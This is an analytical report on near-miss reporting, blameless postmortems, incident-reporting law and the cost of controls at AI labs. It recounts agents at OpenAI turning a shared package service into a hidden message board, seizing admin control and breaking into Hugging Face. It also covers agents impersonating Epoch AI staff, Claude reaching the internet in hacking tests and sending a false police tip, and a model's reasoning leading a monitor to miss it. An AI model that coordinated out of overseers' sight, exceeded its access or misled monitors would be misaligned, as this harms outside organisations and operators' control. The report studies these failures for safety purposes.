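Clinton estimates that the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is a useful share, but it is the company's own retrospective estimate. He also argues that agents with separate tasks don't share biases and blind spots. This seems too strong if they all run on Claude, because they could then fail in the same way. The conventional scanning tools that Anthropic runs alongside the agents are a more independent check.

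Clinton says every control he describes addresses at least one of three threats: compromised agents, poisoned software from outside, and ordinary security vulnerabilities. These don't include mistakes such as an engineer connecting the wrong network. The reviewers may still catch such a mistake, but Anthropic should test them with honest-looking errors as well as malicious ones.

### Valid settings that nobody meant

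A scanner compares a setting with a rule, a pattern or an approved file. It can't find a setting that passes all these checks but doesn't do what people wanted. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers on its contractor platforms seems to have been such a setting. It was a real option, so a check for invalid values would have passed it. A comparison with the approved file would also have passed it if that file contained the same flag. The flag had switched off the logs too, so they could not reveal the problem.

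To catch a fault like this, someone has to write a test that checks whether the system behaves as intended. Clinton gives the example "user A can never read user B's data". For the classifiers, a program could send a harmless test message that they should always block through every route to the model each day. If the model answered, the program would alert someone, even if the settings looked correct.

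The test covers only the routes its author lists, and Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February risk report. To help find missing routes, the company could compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked. A gap of 133 million exchanges would be hard to miss, even if nobody had remembered the contractors.

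## Reporting near misses without blame

Scanners catch the faults their designers expected. People notice other faults as they work, such as a test network that turned out to be open or a job that nearly deleted the wrong files. If they report these faults, the company can fix the cause before it does harm. They are less likely to report a fault if the last person to report one got into trouble.

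### Why near misses are informative and why people hide them

Suppose a company's staff make the same mistake in setting up test networks 60 times a year, and a later safeguard catches it 95% of the time. That leads to 57 near misses and 3 harmful events a year. If staff report 1 in 5 near misses, the company hears about the problem roughly once a month. If fear cuts reporting to 1 in 50, the first report takes more than ten months on average, and the company can expect two or three harmful events by then.

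More generally, if later safeguards catch a share *c* of the mistakes and staff report a share *r* of those near misses, the expected number of harmful events before the first report is:

(1 − *c*) / (*cr*)

With *c* at 95%, cutting *r* from 20% to 2% raises this from about 0.26 to 2.6. The formula assumes that near misses and harmful events have the same causes, which is often only partly true. For example, a company can learn very little about how its weights might leak from a hundred reports of mislabelled charts.

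Studying near misses lets a company learn from experience before an accident happens, which matters most where the first accident could be too serious to learn from. David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI, criticised the company's reliance on finding problems after release and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

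Reporting a near miss mostly benefits other people, though, and most of the burden falls on the person who reports it. She has to write it up, she may hold up a colleague's experiment, and she may worry about her next access review. If she keeps quiet, probably nobody will know, because no harm was done. She may not even think of it as a near miss. If a firewall stops a model that should never have tried to reach the internet, she could easily conclude that the system worked.

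In a survey by the software company GoTo, 83% of office workers and IT leaders feared blame or even dismissal for an AI-related mistake, according to IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture*. Fourteen percent said they had reported AI errors to a leader who told them to keep quiet. Most respondents were ordinary users of AI, so the figures are weak evidence about the companies that build it.

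### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low air traffic control had cleared them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to pilots at TWA.

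The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to it. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead, with FAA funding.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. The form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no copy. After removing details that could identify anyone, they add reports to a public, searchable database. If a hazard needs urgent attention, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

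Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension when four conditions hold:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or doubts about the pilot's competence.
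- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time. This gives her a selfish reason to report quickly, which a general promise to be understanding would not.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. If a report describes one, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so a pilot can't use the system to escape the consequences of a crash.

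An AI company could copy much of this by sending reports to a small team that has no say in promotions or access reviews. Confidentiality would be harder. If only four people can load a particular checkpoint, removing the reporter's name from a report about it does little to hide who they are. The company would have to rely more on a written promise of immunity.

### Google's blameless postmortems

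Google's practice depends on that kind of promise, because colleagues usually know who was involved. In *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Lunney and Lueder describe the postmortems that engineers write after an outage. Each one records what happened, its effects, how people responded, the causes, and the work that should prevent a repeat.

Teams agree in advance which events need a postmortem. Typical triggers include lost data, a release that an engineer had to reverse, and a problem that monitoring missed and a person found. With a fixed list, nobody has to decide whether a colleague's mistake is serious enough to review.

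People writing a near-miss report assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. For the engineer who copied an old configuration and connected a hacking test to the internet, they would write that the template opened the connection and nothing on his screen showed it, which gives the team two things to fix. Writing that he failed to check the network setting would suggest only that he should be more careful. Senior engineers review the draft, the team shares it widely, and each repair gets an owner and a place in the team's list of work.

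Small AI organisations have begun publishing similar accounts. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. They harmed nobody. Trajectory reported a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. That detail is more useful to other firms than a report that someone had been inattentive, because they can respond by arranging cover for absent managers.

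### Telling an error from recklessness

A promise never to punish anyone would also protect people who don't care whom they harm. Safety specialists call the approach that avoids this "just culture". James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) set out a series of questions for judging an unsafe act. David Marx's 2001 guide for hospital executives matched kinds of conduct to responses. Managers now often sum up his advice as consoling people who make errors, coaching those who take risky shortcuts, and disciplining those who are reckless.

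If the person did not intend harm, the investigator first asks whether the person knew they were breaking a rule or taking a risk. The engineer with the copied configuration did not know, so his action counts as an error. Reason adds a substitution test, in which the investigator asks whether another competent person with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, replacing or punishing the engineer will not prevent the next mistake.

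The researcher who opened the test network on a Friday evening knew the rule, so the investigator then asks whether it was workable and how serious she thought the risk was. She believed the connection would be open for ten minutes, and she had no approved way to get the package she needed. Her manager should talk to her about the risk, and someone should set up an approved way to get the package.

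Suppose instead that she had received two alerts that the model was attacking a real company, and muted the alarm so that her run could finish. That would be reckless, because she saw a serious risk to other people and went ahead without a good reason. The company should discipline her even if the attack failed.

The test is based on what people did, regardless of what happened next. If two engineers copy the same faulty file and only one engineer's model finds the open connection, disciplining only that engineer would punish him for bad luck.

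The threat of punishment does little to prevent mistakes people don't know they are making, and it makes them less willing to describe those mistakes afterwards. Critics object that blameless review, which removes that threat, weakens accountability. People may take less care if they know they won't be punished for mistakes, and an outside company whose servers an AI agent has broken into may reasonably want more than a written list of lessons. But people are still accountable under blameless review, because they have to explain fully what happened and complete the repairs.

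This reply is much more convincing when applied to individual employees than to companies. A company decides deliberately how much to spend on safeguards and when to resume a risky test. A regulator can penalise the company for those decisions without anyone punishing the engineer on duty.

Choosing who applies the test is the harder problem. Sidney Dekker, who studies safety, has argued that the line between an honest mistake and recklessness depends on who has the power to draw it. The manager who set the Friday deadline should not decide whether the researcher was reckless in trying to meet it.

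### Whether reporting reduces harm

There is good evidence that protecting people who report mistakes increases reporting. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most reports. In the following year, the country's air traffic service received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, an increase too large to be explained by more mistakes.

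It is much harder to show that reporting reduces harm. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the change is due to NASA's reporting system. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in hospitals and found some evidence that it improved procedures, but little that it improved outcomes for patients.

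The number of near misses a team reports is not a reliable measure of how safely it works. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Those teams had higher recorded error rates, which she attributed to their members feeling more able to admit mistakes. A company that rewards teams for having few near misses will probably get fewer reports and learn less.

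On this evidence, reporting takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, but it can reduce harm only if someone understands the reports and acts on them. OpenAI's staff detected several warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report in August. Its research environment included Artifactory, a service that let agents fetch approved software packages without using the public internet. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for it. This was convenient, but the credential also let agents leave files there for others to find.

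In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents in training tasks they couldn't complete because they couldn't access the necessary files. One agent left a note in Artifactory asking if anyone had the file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. The agents didn't have to hack anything because their shared credential already gave them access. If each workload had its own credential and storage, a note would have reached only the agent that wrote it.

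Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. Calling this a near miss understates it, because on the same day agents in an unrelated workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later break-in.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

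The activity continued until it overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

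Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run looks worst in hindsight, but it might pass the substitution test, because another competent engineer on call might have done the same. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The researchers would have lost their results immediately if the engineer had stopped it, while the danger of continuing was uncertain. Engineers on call need a rule, agreed beforehand, that agents reaching systems outside their task is a reason to stop, even when the task is hacking.

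The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had just found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it fixed the weaknesses they had used. But agents that had learned to cooperate and look for ways out were likely to try again another way. Some of the agents on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so the delay since May had also affected how the model behaved.

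Blaming the people on call would not fix the larger problem. Different staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the responsible leaders were still unaware of it in July. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer could fix what looked like a network problem without realising that an alignment researcher would have found the same event alarming.

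OpenAI is now writing severity-based triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. It also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause activity or approve a restart. These measures, along with a rule that staff should pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, address the decisions that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June, so the rules for responding to an alert probably matter more.

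Until September, staff also had no systematic way to get such events published. After independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, partly in response. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can now flag an incident for investigation and ask for it to be made public. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework would be more useful if those leaders also had to tell the employee what they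 decided and why.

### Searching the logs for events that nobody reported

A reporting scheme can only collect what people notice. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared an English hospital's incident reports with its patients' case notes. Together they contained 324 safety incidents. Staff had reported only 54 of these, or 17%. The case notes contained 303, including 33 that staff had also reported.

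Comparing two sources also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If one finds *n*₁ incidents, the other finds *n*₂ and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

For the hospital, the estimate is 303 × 54 / 33, or about 496 incidents, so around 170 may appear in neither source. The estimate is probably too low, because both sources are likely to include the same conspicuous events. An AI company could do the same calculation with staff reports and a search of its models' transcripts.

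Anthropic began such a search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified the three break-ins among 141,006 runs. It told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped a competitor find incidents it had missed, which is a good argument for sharing such reports across the industry.

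Anthropic wrote that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In context, this mostly meant that it would not blame Irregular for their misunderstanding about the internet connection. That is sensible between partners, but it shows little about how Anthropic treats an employee who makes a mistake.

The first search missed an incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then ran the larger two-stage search of roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

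Like the other three, the January break-in came from an open connection in one of Irregular's tests. If someone had read the January transcript that month and checked Irregular's other tests, the incidents that began in April might not have happened.

The order of events also shows why an outsider's request can help. In July, agents decided which transcripts to search. In August, people had to assemble a complete set for METR, which exposed the gap. A company could routinely find such gaps itself by comparing the list of tests it ran with the list of transcripts it searched.

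A model that searches transcripts can also be misled by what another model wrote in them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A search should therefore check actions against outside evidence, such as network records, before considering the model's stated reasons for them.

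### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders promised to "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes".

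Wang's account makes that promise hard to assess. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting work. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. Her phone showed that inbox and her own as one, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately and asked again for the access to be removed. She also says OpenAI cited her access to that inbox as the reason for dismissing her.

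If this account is complete, the incident involved leftover standing access, an honest mistake and a prompt report. Dismissing her for it would be what a blameless system is meant to prevent. But OpenAI says it found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The other two cases concern contact with outsiders. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs. Security staff examined their phones and found disappearing messages to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says it had not approved the messaging app but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with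 METR, but he wrote in a post quoted by the Associated Press (2026) that talking to METR was his job. All three deny sharing confidential information.

Outsiders can't apply the just-culture test because the two sides disagree about what the researchers did. The researchers say staff were still working out the rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. This matters because someone who breaks a rule that nobody has yet written down clearly is in a very different position from someone who ignores a settled one.

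The dismissal damages reporting whichever side is right. OpenAI's staff have seen a colleague lose her job after, by her account, she admitted a mistake. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He isn't neutral, but fear would be a natural response to a dismissal whose reasons remain private.

OpenAI could reduce it without publishing anyone's personnel file. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could also let an independent person confirm that nothing an employee reported about her own mistake counted against her.

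Outside evaluators may eventually give staff another way to speak up, but they don't yet do for staff what NASA does for pilots. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard for the public but gives no immunity to the employee who spoke.

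### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply after serious harm, so they leave near misses to the company's discretion.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with weights or stealing them; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Rarely |
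| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | Rarely |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Yes |

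California's rule on deception is the main exception to the requirement of actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. If a successful break-in at another company did not meet it, the warning signs in May and June would not either.

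OpenAI notified the European authorities, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's legal duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, and that the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. This leaves a large gap, because companies often test their most capable models internally first.

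The US guidance, published in October by three federal agencies including the standards institute NIST, is closer to what aviation does. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The events of 27 June were probably already an incident by that definition. A control near miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, find the root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting.

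Companies have good reason to hesitate before sharing such reports because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and trials of "safe harbour" arrangements that would encourage companies to report early and frankly. A law could sensibly limit this protection as aviation does, covering prompt reports of events that harmed nobody and leaving companies fully liable for actual harm.

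SB 53 also protects some employees who report their employer. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who believe that the company's work poses a serious danger or breaks the law, and may not retaliate against those who use it. But the law doesn't give an engineer the protection he would need to admit that he left a test network open.

The legal deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. Claude sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

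## What the controls cost researchers in speed

Reporting a near miss takes one person a little time, but access limits, sandboxes, scanners and confirmation gates slow down everyone who works with them, including people who were not about to make a mistake. The delay matters for safety as well as business, because staff who find a control too slow may look for a way around it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both described how new safeguards had slowed their work. Much of that delay came from dangerous behaviour by their models or the threat of outside attack, so it overstates how much preventing human error slows research.

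### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | How it arises | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Time at prompts | A person stops to read and answer a confirmation request. | More prompts |
| Waiting for approval | Work stops until someone else agrees. | Busy or absent approvers |
| Computing overhead | Monitors, scanners and virtual machines use processors that could run experiments. | More model activity to cover |
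| Work made impossible | A rule forbids an experiment, or the approved environment can't run it yet. | Strict rules with no substitute |
| Engineers moved from other tasks | People build and repair safeguards instead of products or research tools. | Old systems with many faults |

The time researchers spend answering prompts from access controls is the easiest delay to measure. If a company has 1,000 researchers who each answer ten prompts a day and spend 30 seconds on each, they spend about 83 hours a day on prompts, or roughly 1% of their combined 8,000 working hours.

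Waiting for approval can take more of researchers' time than prompts do, even though it happens less often. Suppose each researcher asks for extra access once a week and waits four hours for an answer. She works on other things in the meantime but loses an hour to switching between tasks. Across the company, that comes to 1,000 hours a week, compared with about 417 for prompts, and the approvers spend time on the requests too.

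If a new rule stops a team of six from running an experiment for two weeks, and the work they do instead is only half as useful, the company loses 240 hours (6 people × 10 days × 8 hours × ½). That is nearly as much time as all 1,000 researchers lose to prompts in three days. If 50 colleagues are waiting for the result and each loses a tenth of their time, the company loses another 400 hours.

More generally, if *n* people each stop *k* times a day for *t* hours, and a share *u* of that time is wasted, the company loses *nktu* hours a day. Counting interruptions gives only *nk*, which misses the largest losses because *t* can range from 30 seconds to several weeks.

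AI agents add to the lost time, because an agent may sit idle until its user notices a prompt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. If an agent waits ten minutes on average for an answer, agents lose 1,667 hours a day to the 10,000 daily prompts in the example, twenty times the human time. An hour of an agent's time is probably worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, but the number of agents is growing quickly, without a matching increase in the number of people who can answer them.

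### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in money or working hours.

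OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that however long the company took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

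OpenAI imposed further restrictions on 7 August. It could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, so it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In the following week, Astra-class models' computing time on the company's graphics processors (GPUs) fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

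These percentages are enough to estimate the overall loss. If Astra-class models had *A* units of computing time beforehand and other models had *B*, then:

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

This makes *B* about 2.9 times *A*, so Astra accounted for roughly a quarter of all the computing time in the analysis. A 59.2% cut to Astra's computing time removed about 15% of the total, but increased use of other models offset nearly 13 of those 15 percentage points, so the total fell by only about 2%.

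The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute shifted to other work rather than stopping. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean the restrictions reduced research by only 2%. A researcher who wants to know how Astra behaves may learn little from an older model, even if she uses just as much compute. The figures also cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and their baseline is unusual because most of the computing time for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

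Restricting only the newest model may barely reduce the danger if researchers move the same risky experiment to a slightly older model. OpenAI reduced this problem by applying its strictest requirements to all work related to hacking, whichever model it involves.

OpenAI's second training pause, after the September incident, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

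### The price of monitoring

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring has an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, not adjusting its weights. The company now requires this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

A 20% overhead doesn't reduce research by 20%. With a fixed number of processors, a company that monitored everything could do 100/120, or about 83%, of the work it did before. If a share *m* of its computing needs monitoring, the fraction of work it can still do is:

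1 / (1 + 0.2*m*)

If *m* is one half, the company loses about 9% of its capacity. OpenAI doesn't publish its value of *m*, but says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

The overhead would be higher if OpenAI used its most thorough monitor for everything. Instead, small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. Better detectors could reduce the overhead by sending fewer innocent runs to the investigators. The 20% figure could therefore change a lot, although Forkast calls it a "permanent cost layer" and the need to monitor may well be permanent.

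Monitoring also takes people's time. The highest-priority alerts page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Because staff should pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes, a false alarm that is hard to disprove could halt a healthy run. The researcher who owns that run may then resist proposals for a more sensitive monitor.

### Engineers moved to security work

Anthropic started its main security effort in early April 2026, more than three months before it found the break-ins during its tests. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The product teams paused most new features while about 150 product engineers worked on security. Anthropic required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

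If the 150 engineers spent an average of 40 working days on this, they spent 48,000 hours in total. Over the same 40 days, the hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers would spend about 3,300 hours on prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how long each team took, so the real average could be quite different. It also doesn't say what the paused features would have earned.

The July incidents led to further delays. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or a better classifier. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for a month in the spring.

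OpenAI moved people on a similar scale, reportedly reassigning a quarter of its production engineers in August. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people looked for and fixed vulnerabilities across more than 100 service areas. This work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which suggests that a lot of neglected work had built up.

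### Which costs came from human error

The measures of 2026 had several causes, and some were temporary.

| Measure | How long it lasts | What it mainly responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security effort from April | Staff returned to other work; the tighter access continues | Possible attacks and theft, and Anthropic's growing use of agents |
| OpenAI's pause in internal use of a model built for long tasks | Until it had added safeguards | Model behaviour |
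| OpenAI's July shutdown and two-week training pause | Emergency repair | The attack by its agents, which used software flaws and exposed credentials |
| Anthropic's pauses after July | Emergency repair, with some environments held longer | A connection left open by mistake, and model behaviour |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Continuing, though work resumes once it meets them | The model's hacking ability |
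| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | Continuing | Model behaviour |
| OpenAI's code red | A sprint that led to continuous automated checks | Possible outside attacks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Emergency repair | A misconfigured service and a model that used it |
| OpenAI's safety reviews and offline training | Continuing | Model behaviour, and flaws in its sandboxes |

OpenAI paused the long-running model because of new kinds of failure, not human error. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff saw these failures during limited internal use and that existing tests had not captured them. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole tasks and giving users more control. Similarly, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August restrictions to Astra's test results and points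 out that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

Human error is most prominent in Anthropic's pauses after July and OpenAI's pause in September, both of which followed a misconfiguration, but the models' behaviour was also part of the reason for stopping. The continuing delays come mostly from monitoring and containing capable models, and most of them would remain even if engineers never made a mistake. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements, including safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

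Controls aimed specifically at mistakes can slow researchers down much less. If Anthropic had run a one-minute connection test before each of the 141,006 hacking runs it later reviewed, the tests would have taken about 2,350 hours of machine time. Staff would have spent almost no time on them beyond building the test and dealing with failures.

### What software companies learned about approval

The best-known evidence on how approval affects speed comes from ordinary software development. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, examines companies where someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, had to approve changes. Its data come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software.

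Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes research in which outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The researchers concluded that outside approval is worse than having no approval process. They recommend review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated checks that detect and reject bad changes.

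The finding about recovery matters for safety because fixing a mistake, such as closing a test network that an engineer discovers is open, is also a change. If the approval board meets only on Thursdays, the network could stay open for six days. Slow approval also encourages people to submit changes in large batches, where a reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous line.

AI companies should still be careful about applying this result to their own approvals. It is a correlation from surveys, and companies with fragile systems may have introduced boards because their changes kept failing. Approval could then be preventing some failures even if these companies do no better than the rest. The study also measured failures that are common enough to count. A second approver who prevents one release of model weights in ten years would have no visible effect on the failure rate, but would easily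 justify the delay.

The result is therefore a good argument against sending every change to people who don't know the work, but a weak one against asking a knowledgeable colleague to approve the few irreversible actions. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval, and what percentage of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need a person's approval. An AI company could collect the same figures for access requests. If low-risk requests wait as long as requests for model weights, its approvers are probably giving much of their attention to the wrong requests.

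### How friction leads to workarounds

A slow control also protects less than it seems to, because some people avoid it. If a control stops a share *e* of mistakes when people use it, and they bypass it a share *w* of the time, it stops only this share overall:

*e*(1 − *w*)

Suppose a strict sandbox stops 95% of mistakes but is so awkward that researchers run 30% of their jobs elsewhere. It then stops only 66.5% of mistakes overall. A more convenient sandbox that stops 85% of mistakes, and that researchers avoid for only 5% of their jobs, stops about 81%. These invented figures assume that jobs outside the sandbox are no riskier than the rest. In practice they may be riskier, because people are most tempted to skip a control when they are doing something unusual in a hurry. A job outside the sandbox may also leave no record to check.

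There is little public evidence of how often this happens at frontier AI companies. In the closest example, OpenAI staff reportedly made a habit of modifying their sandboxes. The Indian Express doesn't say whether they wanted to avoid delays or needed features the tools lacked. The risk is similar either way, because staff were changing a tool that didn't fit their work.

Controls are therefore safer when they are easy to use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, calls for much stronger security at frontier AI companies but warns that proposals which ignore the burden of implementation will lead to further inertia. It recommends that companies survey staff widely and regularly about how tighter security would affect what they work on and where. Surveys would help, although people may not admit to their employer that they take shortcuts. The company could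 also compare the jobs running on its machines with those registered in its approved sandboxes, and ask the owners of any unregistered jobs what they needed.

### The dispute over speed

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, argued that competition leaves AI companies little room for security. In a post quoted by Reuters, he wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from hostile states. If only one company slows down, it alone loses time, and a rival may release the better model.

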